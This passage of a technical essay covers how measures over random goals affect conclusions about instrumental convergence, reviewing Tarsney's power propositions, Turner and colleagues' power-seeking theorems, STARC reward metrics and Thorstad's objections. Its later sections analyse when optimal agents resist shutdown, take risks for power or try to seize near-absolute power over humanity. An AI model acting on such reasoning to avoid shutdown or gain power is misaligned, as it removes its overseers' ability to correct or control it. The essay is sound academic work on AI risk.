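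Suppose we have 70% credence in a theory that ranks A above B and B above C, and 30% in one that ranks B above C and C above A. Then A beats B by 1.4 points to 1.3. If we split C into two versions that are equally good on both theories, B wins by 2.3 to 2.1. MacAskill's solution is a measure over all possible options. If each version of C has half the weight of the original, beating both earns one point in total and A wins again.

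We can also weight outcomes when we define variance, using positive weights w₁, ..., wₙ that add up to 1. The mean of a utility function u is then w₁u₁ + ... + wₙuₙ, and its variance is the weighted average of the squared differences from this mean. The corresponding inner product of u with another utility function v is w₁u₁v₁ + ... + wₙuₙvₙ. Each set of weights therefore defines its own angles between goals, sphere and uniform measure.

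An agent who wants only A has utilities (1, 0, 0), and one who wants only B has utilities (0, 1, 0). The variance of such a goal is w(1 − w), where w is the weight of the outcome the agent wants.

| | Equal weights | Weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of "only A" | 2/9 | 1/4 |
| Variance of "only B" | 2/9 | 3/16 |
| Angle between "only A" and "only B" | 120° | 125.3° |
| Angle between "only B" and "only C" | 120° | 109.5° |
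| Chance that A is best | 33.3% | 30.4% |
| Chance that B is best | 33.3% | 34.8% |

The goals "only A" and "only B" have the same utility profile, but unequal weights give them different variances, so variance normalization stretches "only B" more. Swapping A and B then no longer preserves angles, which violates the second condition of Durand and colleagues' theorem.

We can draw a goal from the uniform measure for a given set of weights by drawing the utility of each outcome i independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/wᵢ, where wᵢ is the outcome's weight. The utility of an outcome with a large weight varies less, so that outcome is less often the best or the worst. If B and C have equal weights, the chance that A is best falls towards 25% as A's weight approaches 1, and rises towards 50% as its weight approaches 0.

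The 30.4% in the table equals the chance that an agent prefers chocolate in a random cup to both alternatives. They match because if we split chocolate into two versions, give all four outcomes equal weight and then average the two versions, we get the uniform measure for the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Dividing an outcome more finely can therefore have the same effect as giving it more weight.

Weights can also cancel the effect of splitting. If chocolate, vanilla and no ice cream each have weight 1/3, we can give each of the two versions of chocolate weight 1/6. The utilities of the two versions then have variance 6, and their average has variance 3, the same as the utilities of vanilla and no ice cream. The chance that the agent most prefers chocolate in a random cup is again 1/3. This works however finely we split the outcomes, as long as the versions' probabilities are proportional to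 their weights.

However, the chance that the best outcome is a version of chocolate rises from 50% with four equal weights to 56%, because the versions of chocolate now have more variable utilities than the other outcomes and so are more often the best or worst. Weights that protect predictions from splitting when an agent can't control a detail can therefore make predictions more sensitive to splitting when the agent can control it.

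### Whose weights?

MacAskill and colleagues' geometrical argument for variance normalization gives all options equal weight when there are finitely many. But they say their methods in general require a measure over all possible options, and they consider using the decision-maker's current credences about options. They reject this because her credences change as she learns and makes decisions, which would change how the theories compare. She might even have to choose one option knowing that, if she did, she would wish she had chosen another.

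MacAskill and colleagues instead use what they call her fundamental prior, a set of prior credences that don't change over time. For a subjective Bayesian, this prior is just a psychological fact about her. An objective Bayesian thinks there are also facts about what it should be. MacAskill and colleagues don't take sides, because any prior is enough to define a variance.

Different people have different priors, so comparing their utilities requires a common prior. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this creates no additional problem, since we already need common probabilities to combine people's preferences coherently. But a measure over random goals has no decision-maker whose prior we could use. Whoever states the measure must supply the weights, and two people with different priors will disagree about which goals are typical.

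If a prior over outcomes supplies the weights, random agents would also tend to feel most strongly about the least likely outcomes. Under the resulting uniform measure, the utility of an outcome with a prior probability of one in a million varies about 700 times as widely as that of an outcome with a prior probability of one half. A prior is meant to describe what might happen, and it is not obvious why it should affect what agents want in this way.

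### When agents can't compare every gamble

Equivalence under positive affine transformations depends on agents having preferences over all lotteries, whatever their probabilities. In the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, agents instead have preferences over propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true.

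Broome explains that Bolker's version has no basic outcomes, because every proposition divides into more specific ones. A swim, for example, could come with or without a cramp, and a swimmer with a cramp might or might not drown. So there is no final list of outcomes that a symmetric measure could treat alike.

The same preferences also fit more utility functions. Bolker proved that we can replace U with

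U′ = (aU + b)/(cU + d),

where ad − bc is positive and cU + d is positive for every proposition, if we also multiply the probability of each proposition by its value of cU + d. The new probability of a certain truth must still be 1. Positive affine transformations are the special case in which c is 0.

Suppose an agent thinks that exactly one of X, Y and Z is true, and doesn't care how it comes about. The table shows her probabilities and utilities before and after a transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = 1/2 and d = 1.

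| Proposition | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| X or Y | 3/4 | −0.33 | 5/8 | −0.4 |
| Y | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| X or Z | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Y or Z | 3/4 | 0.33 | 7/8 | 0.29 |
| Z | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 0.67 |

Both pairs of columns rank the propositions in the same order, but the range-normalized utility m of the middle possibility, Y, rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If we replace 1/2 with another value of c between −1 and 1, m becomes (1 + c)/2, which can be anything between 0 and 1. So this agent's preferences over propositions don't determine whether m exceeds 0.9. On the circle for three outcomes, these different descriptions of the same preferences count as different goals.

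Broome says that Bolker and Jeffrey explain the difference by the gambles that other theories allow. If an agent could compare Y with an arbitrary gamble between X and Z, her preferences would determine m. But such gambles may be causally impossible. For instance, no coin toss can decide whether tomorrow's weather is fine. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, propositions keep the probabilities the agent actually gives them, so there are fewer preferences from which to determine m.

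Only positive affine transformations remain when, for example, utilities are unbounded both above and below, since cU + d would then be negative for some propositions unless c were 0. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* states the general result that probabilities are unique exactly when utilities are unique up to a linear transformation. We could also recover the usual goals by stipulating the agent's probabilities. Otherwise, a measure over preferences has to cover beliefs and desires together.

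### Reward functions

Reinforcement learning, a way of training artificial agents, raises a similar question about equivalence. A reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each transition from state s to state s′ under action a. A policy specifies how the agent acts in each state. The agent evaluates a policy by its expected total reward, with each step's reward multiplied by one more factor of γ than the previous step's, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.

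Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, cite a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if we can turn one into the other by combining three operations:

- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each transition. Along any path, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state, so no policy gains an advantage.
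- Redistribution over successor states changes the rewards for the states that an action might lead to, but keeps the expected reward of taking that action in that state the same.

Potential shaping includes adding a constant to all rewards, but redistribution has no counterpart among positive affine transformations. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 are equivalent to rewards of 2 and 2. The difference would matter if the agent could choose between the two states, but its policies can't change these probabilities. As in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, more utility functions are equivalent because the agent can't bring about every lottery.

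The equivalence therefore depends on the environment. If the first state became three times as likely as the second, the expected rewards would be 3 and 2, and the two reward functions might rank policies differently. So two environments with the same states and actions can have different spaces of goals.

STARC metrics, short for standardised reward comparison metrics, measure distances between reward functions after removing these differences. The procedure has three steps:

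1. Apply a linear map that picks one representative of all the reward functions that differ only by shaping and redistribution.
2. Divide the representative by its norm, a measure of its size, unless it is zero.
3. Measure the distance between the two resulting reward functions.

With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. Redistribution accounts for 360 dimensions of this space and shaping for another 10, which leaves 30. Dividing by a norm reduces the remaining space to a 29-dimensional surface.

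For the linear map, we could fix any policy and compute the value of each state under it. We then replace each reward with the action's expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. A different fixed policy can give a different representative. We could instead pick the smallest representative, but this also requires a way of measuring size. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the smallest representative is unique for every weighted Euclidean norm but not for the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute reward.

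Dividing by a norm still requires choosing which norm to use, much like the choice between variance and range. Skalse and colleagues allow the Euclidean norm, the sum of absolute values and the maximum norm, among others. They also allow dividing by the gap between the expected total rewards of the best and worst policies, which is a form of range normalization.

Such choices can even break the symmetry between outcomes. To illustrate their method, Skalse and colleagues describe a normalization of ordinary utility functions that sets the utility of one chosen outcome to 0 and the Euclidean length to 1. With three outcomes and C set to 0, the possible pairs of utilities for A and B form a circle. If we spread probability evenly around it, C is the best outcome with probability 1/4, because A and B must both have negative utility. A and B are each best with probability 3/8.

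Skalse and colleagues prove that for any two STARC metrics for the same environment, there are positive numbers l and u such that the second distance is always between l and u times the first. This is enough for their purpose of bounding how much an agent could lose by optimizing one reward function instead of another. But it doesn't determine probabilities, because in high dimensions small differences in length compound into large differences in volume. If one distance is between one and two times another on a surface of dimension 29, the volumes they give a region can differ by a factor of up to 2²⁹, or about 540 million.

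Skalse and colleagues also tested how well different distances track this loss, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. With one way of picking representatives, the correlation was 0.856 with the Euclidean norm for both normalization and distance and 0.873 with the sum of absolute values, so the round sphere was not the best choice even for this purpose.

Skalse and Abate also consider a coarser equivalence, under which two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. For an agent that can pick any one of three outcomes, all goals with the same unique best outcome would be equivalent. This may be enough to predict what an optimal agent does, but it discards the agent's preferences among the outcomes it rejects.

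### Infinitely many outcomes

Infinitely many outcomes can't all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Suitable unequal weights still define a variance and a sphere, but this sphere has no rotation-invariant probability measure. Each goal on the sphere has coordinates along infinitely many perpendicular directions, and their squares add up to 1. Rotation invariance would give every coordinate the same expected square, but infinitely many equal nonnegative numbers add up to either 0 or infinity. Yamasaki (1972), in *Invariant Measure of the Infinite Dimensional Rotation Group*, uses this argument to show that the group of rotations has no invariant probability measure either. If we draw each coordinate independently from a standard normal, we can't scale the result to length 1, because the squares have an infinite sum. *Diffusion on a Hilbert Space Equipped with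 a Shift- and Rotation-Invariant Measure* (2019) constructs an invariant measure on the whole space by requiring additivity only for finitely many sets at a time, but this isn't a probability measure on the sphere. A probability measure can still be symmetric under permutations of the outcomes, for example if we draw the utilities of an infinite sequence of outcomes independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

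## Which conclusions about random goals hold under every symmetric measure?

Under a symmetric measure, relabelling the outcomes never changes a probability, and some conclusions follow from this alone. Suppose an agent with a random goal can pick any one of k outcomes and get it for certain. If ties have probability 0, each outcome is its favourite with probability 1/k, because swapping two outcomes turns the goals that favour one into the goals that favour the other. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea to an agent that cares only about its next reward. If the rewards for different states are independent and have the same distribution, any two states it could enter next are equally likely to have the highest reward.

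Any probability that depends only on how the agent ranks the outcomes is the same whether profiles are flat, bell-shaped or anything else. This includes the probability 1/k that a given outcome ranks first. For example, an agent choosing between a set of nine outcomes and a separate set with one outcome picks the larger set with probability 90%. The result does depend on k, which changes if we split outcomes.

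### Correlation with a fixed goal

We can also ask how much a random goal has in common with a particular goal, such as our own. Let v be the fixed goal and u the random one, both with mean 0 and length 1. Their correlation is

r = u₁v₁ + ... + uₙvₙ,

which is the cosine of the angle between them on the sphere. It is 1 if the goals are identical and −1 if they are opposites. Under every symmetric measure, r has mean 0 and variance exactly 1/(n − 1).

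To derive this, we need three averages over the random goal:

- Each uᵢ has the same average by symmetry. The entries always sum to 0, so this average is 0, and so is the mean of r.
- Each uᵢ² has the same average. The squares always sum to 1, so this average is 1/n.
- Each product uᵢuⱼ of two different entries has the same average c. The square of the sum of all entries is 0, and it consists of n squares and n(n − 1) products. Therefore 1 + n(n − 1)c = 0, and c = −1/(n(n − 1)).

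Expanding r² gives each uᵢ² the coefficient vᵢ² and each uᵢuⱼ the coefficient vᵢvⱼ. The coefficients of the squares sum to 1, and those of the products sum to −1 because the entries of v sum to 0. The average of r² is therefore 1/n + 1/(n(n − 1)) = 1/(n − 1).

Jaffrey and Dushkoff (2020), in *Analytic Formulas for the Sample Moments of the Sample Correlation over Permutations*, give the same two values for the correlation between two variables when one of them is shuffled in every possible way. Their result holds for every symmetric measure because each one is a mixture of such shuffles. Larson and Owen (2014), in *Moment based gene set tests*, found a more general formula. It implies that, for two fixed goals v and w, the product of their correlations with a random goal averages 1/(n − 1) times the correlation between v and w. This average is the same under every symmetric measure, including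 the uniform measure on the sphere.

With a million outcomes, the standard deviation of r is 0.001. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of random goals have a correlation with v outside the range from −0.01 to 0.01.

The mean and variance don't determine the whole distribution, however. Jaffrey and Dushkoff's formula for the average of r³ depends on how skewed both lists are. Suppose the goal v is to bring about a single outcome out of a million, and every random agent also has a single-outcome goal. Then one agent in a million has exactly the goal v, and the goals of all the others have a correlation of −0.000001 with it. Under the uniform measure on the sphere, an exact match has probability 0, but correlations of about 0.001 in either direction are common. The variance is the same in both cases.

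A correlation near 0 also doesn't determine how bad a random agent's favourite outcome is under v. If there are no ties, this favourite is equally likely to be any of the n outcomes, so its utility under v is distributed like that of an outcome picked at random. Suppose each outcome is either acceptable or disastrous under v. The favourite is disastrous with probability 99.9% if one outcome in a thousand is acceptable, but only 0.1% if 999 in a thousand are. In both cases, the correlation has mean 0 and the same tiny variance.

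Two goals can be very highly correlated even when the best outcome under one is the worst under the other. For example, if a goal's utilities over a million outcomes follow a bell curve, raising the utility of the worst outcome to just above that of the best produces a new goal whose correlation with the old one is above 0.9999.

### Random agents and sets of lotteries

Because most choices don't lead straight to a certain outcome, Tarsney works with decision trees. The agent's choices and chance events together determine a path through the tree, and each path ends in one of at least three outcomes. A strategy for the whole tree yields a lottery over outcomes, so the agent has a set of available lotteries at every position. An expected utility maximizer values a position by the best lottery available there. Because the agent can randomize between strategies, each set includes all mixtures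 of its members. With three outcomes, the set is a polygon, a line segment or a point inside the triangle of all lotteries.

Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a symmetric distribution that gives total indifference probability 0 and is regular, meaning that every set of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability. These conditions are meant to capture ignorance about what an agent wants. They don't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent or uniformly distributed. A random agent has a randomly generated utility function, maximizes expected utility, and chooses at random between equally good options.

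Suppose the agent must choose between two positions, A and B, and A gives it more power by some definition. Power in this sense is weakly convergent if, for every such pair of positions and every distribution that meets the three conditions, a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose A in every such case, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses A with probability 1 in every such case.

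Tarsney gives four definitions of power and proves one proposition about each. The last column of the table shows the strongest kind of convergence he finds.

| Kind of power | A gives more power than B if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion (Proposition 1) | A offers every lottery that B offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority (Proposition 2) | All of B's lotteries are in the interior of A's set | Absolute |
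| Permuted inclusion (Proposition 3) | After some relabelling of the outcomes in B's lotteries, A offers all of them and at least one more | Weak |
| Permuted interiority (Proposition 4) | After some relabelling of the outcomes in B's lotteries, they are all in the interior of A's set | Strict |

A lottery is in the interior of A's set if the set also contains every lottery sufficiently close to it. So if B's options are in the interior of A's set, A extends them in every direction.

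### When one position offers everything the other does

If A includes B, no agent does worse by choosing A. To prove Proposition 1, we also need agents who do strictly better. Let L be a lottery that only A offers. Since B's set contains all mixtures of its members and includes its boundary, some plane separates L from it. An agent whose goal points perpendicular to this plane, toward L's side, prefers L to everything B offers. So do agents with sufficiently similar goals, and by regularity these goals have positive probability.

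Let q be the total probability of goals that strictly prefer A. Agents with any other goal are indifferent and toss a coin, so a random agent chooses A with probability q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2. If B offers k certain outcomes and A offers the same k plus one more, q is 1/(k + 1) under every symmetric measure without ties. The agent then chooses A with probability 75% if k is 1 and 55% if k is 9.

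For Proposition 2, let L be the agent's favourite among B's lotteries. Because L is in the interior of A's set, that set also contains a lottery that shifts a little of L's probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. Every agent except a totally indifferent one prefers that lottery to L, so a random agent chooses A with probability 1.

Neither proof uses symmetry. Proposition 1 needs regularity and Proposition 2 needs only the exclusion of total indifference, so both also hold for measures that favour particular outcomes.

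Tarsney uses these two propositions to defend some familiar claims about instrumental convergence. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery left. If it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then survival leaves it with that lottery and possibly others. Free information can't remove any lotteries, because the agent can ignore what it learns. The case for acquiring resources is weaker, since it assumes that things like money and energy help with every possible goal.

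Interiority also implies that agents will take risks for power. Suppose an agent can either have B for certain or accept a small chance of a bad outcome and otherwise get A. If all of B's set lies in the interior of A's, every agent that isn't totally indifferent accepts the gamble when the risk is small enough, although how small depends on its goal. If A's set merely includes B's, some agents do no better with A than with B, so they won't take any risk to get it.

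These results are arguably almost true by definition. Tarsney accepts that the mathematics is elementary but thinks a bigger limitation is that the conditions rarely hold. Most real choices give up some possibilities to gain others, so neither position includes the other.

### Why normalization makes no difference

The choice between A and B depends only on the agent's preferences between lotteries, so we can describe the agents who choose A as a set of goals. For both range and variance normalization, permuting the utilities before normalizing gives the same result as permuting them afterward. Every symmetric distribution over utility functions therefore gives a symmetric measure over goals.

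Tarsney's definition of regularity needs rewording because it relies on volume in the cube of all utility functions with values between 0 and 1. Range-normalized functions lie on the surface of this cube, which has no volume, so a distribution over these functions alone isn't regular by that definition. But the agents would make the same choices with any other utility functions that represent the same goals, and the proofs only require every open region of the sphere to have positive probability.

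The uniform measure on the sphere and the uniform measure after range normalization both meet this condition, as do the measures we get by fixing the gap between the mean and the best or worst utility. The propositions therefore apply to all of them, but how far a probability is above 50% can still depend on the measure.

### Comparing positions after relabelling

Permuted inclusion lets us compare positions that offer different outcomes. Suppose that swapping the first two outcomes turns every lottery that position B offers into one that position A offers. If an agent prefers B, then swapping its utilities for these two outcomes makes it prefer A. An agent whose goal is drawn from a symmetric measure is therefore at least as likely to prefer A as to prefer B.

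Agents can be equally likely to choose A and B even if A offers more lotteries. In Tarsney's example, B offers only the lottery (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). A offers (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which is the same lottery with the first two outcomes swapped, and also (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Agents who prefer the first outcome to the second choose B, and agents with the opposite preference choose A. The extra lottery helps only agents who would have chosen A anyway, so the convergence is weak but not strict.

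Tarsney states Propositions 3 and 4 for every permutation, but they are true only if the permutation swaps outcomes in pairs. They can fail when it moves three outcomes in a cycle. Suppose each agent wants just one of three outcomes, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one it wants. The table shows the chance of getting that outcome under three lotteries, where each lottery shifts the previous one's probabilities by one place.

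| The agent wants | X = (0.6, 0.4, 0) | Y = (0, 0.6, 0.4) | Z = (0.4, 0, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Outcome 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Outcome 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Two thirds of agents prefer Y to X, two thirds prefer Z to Y, and two thirds prefer X to Z, a pattern known in voting theory as a Condorcet cycle. X and Y give equal power by the definition of permuted inclusion, so weak convergence would require a random agent to be equally likely to choose either. This measure isn't regular, but regular measures that put almost all their probability near these three goals give almost the same result. A cycle of three outcomes guarantees only that at least a third of agents find the relabelled lottery no worse. If the measure is also unchanged by reversal, an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two lotteries, so this cycle disappears.

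With the restriction to swaps, Proposition 4 has a short proof. Let B* be the position that offers B's lotteries after the relabelling. These lotteries are all in the interior of A's set, so every agent that isn't totally indifferent prefers A to B*. By symmetry, agents are as likely to prefer B* to B as B to B*. Some agents slightly prefer B to B* but prefer A to both, and their goals have positive probability, so more than half of random agents choose A. An agent can still choose B if its favourite outcome is much more likely there.

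### Counting permutations of a reward function

Turner and colleagues had already counted permutations to find out which actions are optimal for "most" reward functions. Their agents move between finitely many states and receive a reward that depends on the state. An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many of the function's permutations favour this action as favour the alternative.

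This count weights all permutations of a reward function equally but doesn't compare reward functions with different profiles. Every symmetric measure is a mixture of these equally weighted sets of permutations. So if, for every reward function, one action is optimal for at least as many permutations as another, it is at least as likely to be optimal under every symmetric measure. Turner and colleagues prove a version of this as a lemma. They also require the relabelling to swap states in pairs, which avoids the problem with cycles like the one above.

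Their main example is a small environment in which the agent can shut down permanently, enter the left-hand room or enter the right-hand room. In the right-hand room, it can stay in either of two states forever. In the left-hand room, it can stay in one state or alternate between that state and another. Whenever a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards of corresponding states makes going right better, so going right tends to be optimal.

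If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown is optimal only if it has a higher reward than the three other states where the agent could stay. Under any symmetric measure without ties, the probability of this is 1/4. Shutdown is certainly optimal if it also has a higher reward than the state the agent can visit only in alternation with another, and the probability that it beats all four states is 1/5. So under any such measure, the probability that shutdown is optimal is between 20% and 25%.

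Turner and colleagues ask whether power-seeking becomes more pronounced when many different swaps work instead of one. In a simple case it does. Suppose one action leads to a set of lotteries, and another lets the agent choose among m copies of that set, each with its own outcomes. The 1/k result applies to whole sets as well as single outcomes, so if ties have probability 0, the second action makes the best of the m + 1 sets available with probability m/(m + 1).

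Their definition of power, which differs from Tarsney's, is roughly the reward an agent could obtain from a state onwards by acting optimally, averaged over random reward functions. An action that gives more power in this sense isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, going north gives access to three final states, while going north-east leads more directly to two of them. If the rewards are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, going north gives power 3/4 and going north-east gives 2/3. But going north is optimal only when the third state is the best, which has probability 1/3.

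If the detour carried no penalty, Proposition 1 would apply to this example. A third of agents would strictly prefer north and the rest would toss a coin, so 2/3 would go north. Even a tiny penalty makes all the indifferent agents go north-east, which reduces the share going north to 1/3. If a larger set of options carries a penalty, most agents may not choose it, even though it includes every option in the smaller set.

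Turner and colleagues stress that their theorems don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The theorems concern optimal behaviour, which trained systems rarely achieve. They also note that some permutations may be more likely than others, because designers try to specify good reward functions.

### Is this enough for the argument from power-seeking?

The argument from power-seeking concludes that advanced artificial agents could cause an existential catastrophe by taking power from humanity. Thorstad separates three claims that people make about instrumental convergence:

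- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

According to Thorstad, the argument needs the third claim, and neither of the other two implies it. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

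He raises three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The first is that the theorems mainly support a different claim, that agents will resist shutdown. The second is that an agent that wants to preserve its options may have no reason to disempower anyone. The third is that an agent that seeks the ability to achieve its goals may have the goal of benefiting humanity.

Another objection is that the threat would be easy to remove by replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In the two-room environment, a Dreamland of 1,000 states would contain the best long-run option with a probability of at least 99.6% under any symmetric measure without ties. This solution would work if agents really went there, but if they saw its states as much alike instead, then counting states is not a good way to predict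 their behaviour.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that we can't predict much about what an agent will do from the permutations of its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and doesn't think he could easily have had these values the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is true of a superintelligent agent with a reasonable capacity for moral learning.

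Tarsney wrote partly in response to an earlier critique, Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and his results answer some of these objections better than others. The point about permutations affects neither Proposition 2, which holds for every goal except total indifference, nor the first half of Proposition 1, that no agent does worse with a larger set of lotteries. Dreamland isn't a counterexample to either proposition. If an agent can stay outside and still enter later, its options outside include entering. If it has to decide now, neither position's options include the other's, so neither proposition applies.

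The bank robbery is a harder case. Utilities in Tarsney's framework cover everything about the final outcome, including harm to others. If robbing the bank makes some harmless outcomes unavailable, then the option of robbing it doesn't include the option of staying honest, and Propositions 1 and 2 don't apply. An agent might also object to seeking power whatever the outcome. Tarsney leaves such preferences out of the model, but suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it.

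Tarsney's best reply to the demand for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any agent, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose an agent's best outcome has utility 1, its worst has utility 0, and a failed attempt to gain absolute power leads to the worst. The agent will try if its chance of success exceeds the expected utility of not trying. An agent that can expect 0.3 without seizing power needs a chance above 30%, while one that can expect 0.95 needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than for agents in a world where many parties hold each other in check. Even then, not every pair of positions can be ranked by power.

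One agent can have absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept whatever toppings any of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, more power for one tends to mean less for the others.

If an agent with absolute power has a goal drawn from a symmetric measure without ties, it is equally likely to bring about any of the n outcomes, so the probability of a catastrophe for humanity is the share of those outcomes that are catastrophic. This calculation, like Propositions 3 and 4, depends on the assumption that a goal is as likely as any of its permutations. Thorstad disputes this assumption for trained agents, and Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of actual artificial agents will be random or nearly random.

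## Which conclusions about random goals change with the measure?

Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent can either have C for sure or take an even chance of A or B. It prefers C if C's utility is above the average of the other two. Under a symmetric measure without ties, C is equally likely to be the agent's best, middle or worst outcome. The agent takes C if it is the best and gambles if it is the worst. If C is in the middle, the agent takes it only if m, the range-normalized utility of the middle outcome, exceeds 1/2. So the probability of choosing C is 1/3 plus a third of the probability that m exceeds 1/2, which can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3 depending on the measure.

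If every agent considers exactly one outcome good and is indifferent between the other two, the good outcome is A or B for two thirds of agents, and those agents gamble. If every agent instead considers exactly one outcome bad and is indifferent between the other two, the bad outcome is A or B for two thirds of agents, and those agents take C.

If the measure is unchanged by reversal and no agent is indifferent between the options, the probability of choosing C is exactly 1/2. Reversal swaps the agents who prefer C with those who prefer the gamble, so the two groups have the same probability. This argument applies to any two lotteries, even if the measure isn't symmetric under permutations. For example, if half of all agents have the ice cream goal and half have its opposite, any choice between two lotteries splits them evenly, unless they are all indifferent.

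Without reversal symmetry, the odds can be uneven. If we set the mean minus the worst utility to 1 and spread probability evenly, 44.4% of agents choose C. If we instead set the best utility minus the mean to 1, 55.6% do.

The argument also fails if an option lets the agent choose among several lotteries, because the agent's favourite among them becomes its least favourite after reversal. So reversal symmetry doesn't rule out the earlier result that an agent has a 90% chance of preferring a choice among nine outcomes to a tenth outcome alone.

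### Eliminating an outcome or boosting one

Tarsney uses a choice between two sets of lotteries to prove that some positions can't be ranked by power in a way that predicts what random agents choose. With n outcomes, one position lets the agent eliminate any one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/(n − 1). The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/(n + 2), leaving each of the others with 1/(n + 2).

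An agent that is easy to please, considering one outcome bad and all the others equally good, eliminates the bad outcome. If the agent is instead hard to please and considers all outcomes but one equally bad, it boosts the good one. With ten outcomes, boosting gives this agent a 25% chance of the good outcome, compared with 11% from eliminating a bad one.

Some symmetric, regular measures put almost all their probability near goals that are easy to satisfy, and others put it near goals that are hard to satisfy. Whichever position we rank higher, a random agent is more likely to choose the other under some measure. Ranking the positions equally doesn't help, because weak convergence would then require the agent to be equally likely to choose either under every measure. So no ranking that covers all pairs of positions is even weakly convergent (Tarsney's Proposition 5).

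For example, the result rules out a ranking based on the highest probability an agent can give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all such sets. With three outcomes, this average is higher for eliminating (0.69) than for boosting (0.65), but hard-to-please agents still boost.

Permutations can't settle the choice, because the agent decides for itself which outcome to eliminate or boost. Only its utility profile matters. Compared with a lottery that makes all n outcomes equally likely, eliminating the worst outcome raises expected utility by

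(mean − min)/(n − 1),

and boosting the best one raises it by

2(max − mean)/(n + 2).

With three outcomes and utilities 0, m and 1, eliminating is better if m exceeds 1/3. Tarsney doesn't calculate how often this happens under particular measures, but we can for the four used earlier.

| What the normalization sets to 1 | Eliminate, 3 outcomes | Eliminate, 4 outcomes | Eliminate, a million outcomes |
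|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 66.7% | 50% | Almost 0% |
| Variance | 68.2% | 50% | Almost 0% |
| Mean minus worst | 50% | 25% | Almost 0% |
| Best minus mean | 80% | 75% | Almost 100% |

The two 50% entries for four outcomes follow from reversal. With n = 4, the denominators make eliminating better exactly when the mean is further from the worst utility than from the best. Reversal swaps these two distances, so any measure it leaves unchanged gives each choice a probability of 50% if ties have probability 0. With three outcomes, the formulas favour eliminating slightly more than with four, so every such measure gives eliminating a probability of at least 50%. With five or more, they favour boosting, so boosting has a probability of at least 50%. Reversal symmetry therefore determines which choice is at least as likely as the other, but not the size of the difference. With three outcomes,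 for example, the probability of eliminating is 100% if m is always 1/2, and 50% if m is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

When n is large, an agent prefers boosting to eliminating if twice the distance from the mean to the best utility exceeds the distance from the worst to the mean. In a typical flat or bell-shaped profile, the best and worst utilities are about equally far from the mean, so almost every agent boosts. In a mirrored exponential profile over a million outcomes, the best utility is only about 1 above the mean and the worst is about 13.4 below it, so almost every agent eliminates. These preferences are very weak. For example, an agent with a flat profile gains about a millionth of its utility range by boosting and half as much by eliminating.

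### A choice that separates the two uniform measures

The two uniform measures agree about eliminating and boosting, but they can also make opposite predictions with near certainty. Suppose there are a million outcomes, and an agent can choose between two kinds of influence:

- It can name any half of the outcomes and get one of them at random.
- It can have a 30% chance of its favourite outcome and otherwise get one of the million at random.

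An agent with a typical flat profile expects a range-normalized utility of 0.75 from naming half of the outcomes. An agent with a typical bell-shaped profile expects only about 0.58, because most outcomes in the better half are close to the middle of its range. Both expect 0.65 from the chance of their favourite outcome. So almost all agents name half under the uniform measure after range normalization, but almost all take the chance of their favourite under the uniform measure on the sphere.

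This fits Tarsney's observation that an agent most of whose utilities are tightly clustered, with a few extremes, will want influence over the extremes, while an agent whose utilities cluster near 0 and 1 will want to secure an outcome in the upper half. Both measures are unchanged by permutations and reversal, so those symmetries don't determine even which choice is more likely.

### Gallow's random desires

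Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, the published version of the draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns a utility to each way the world could be and puts three conditions on our probabilities for these utilities:

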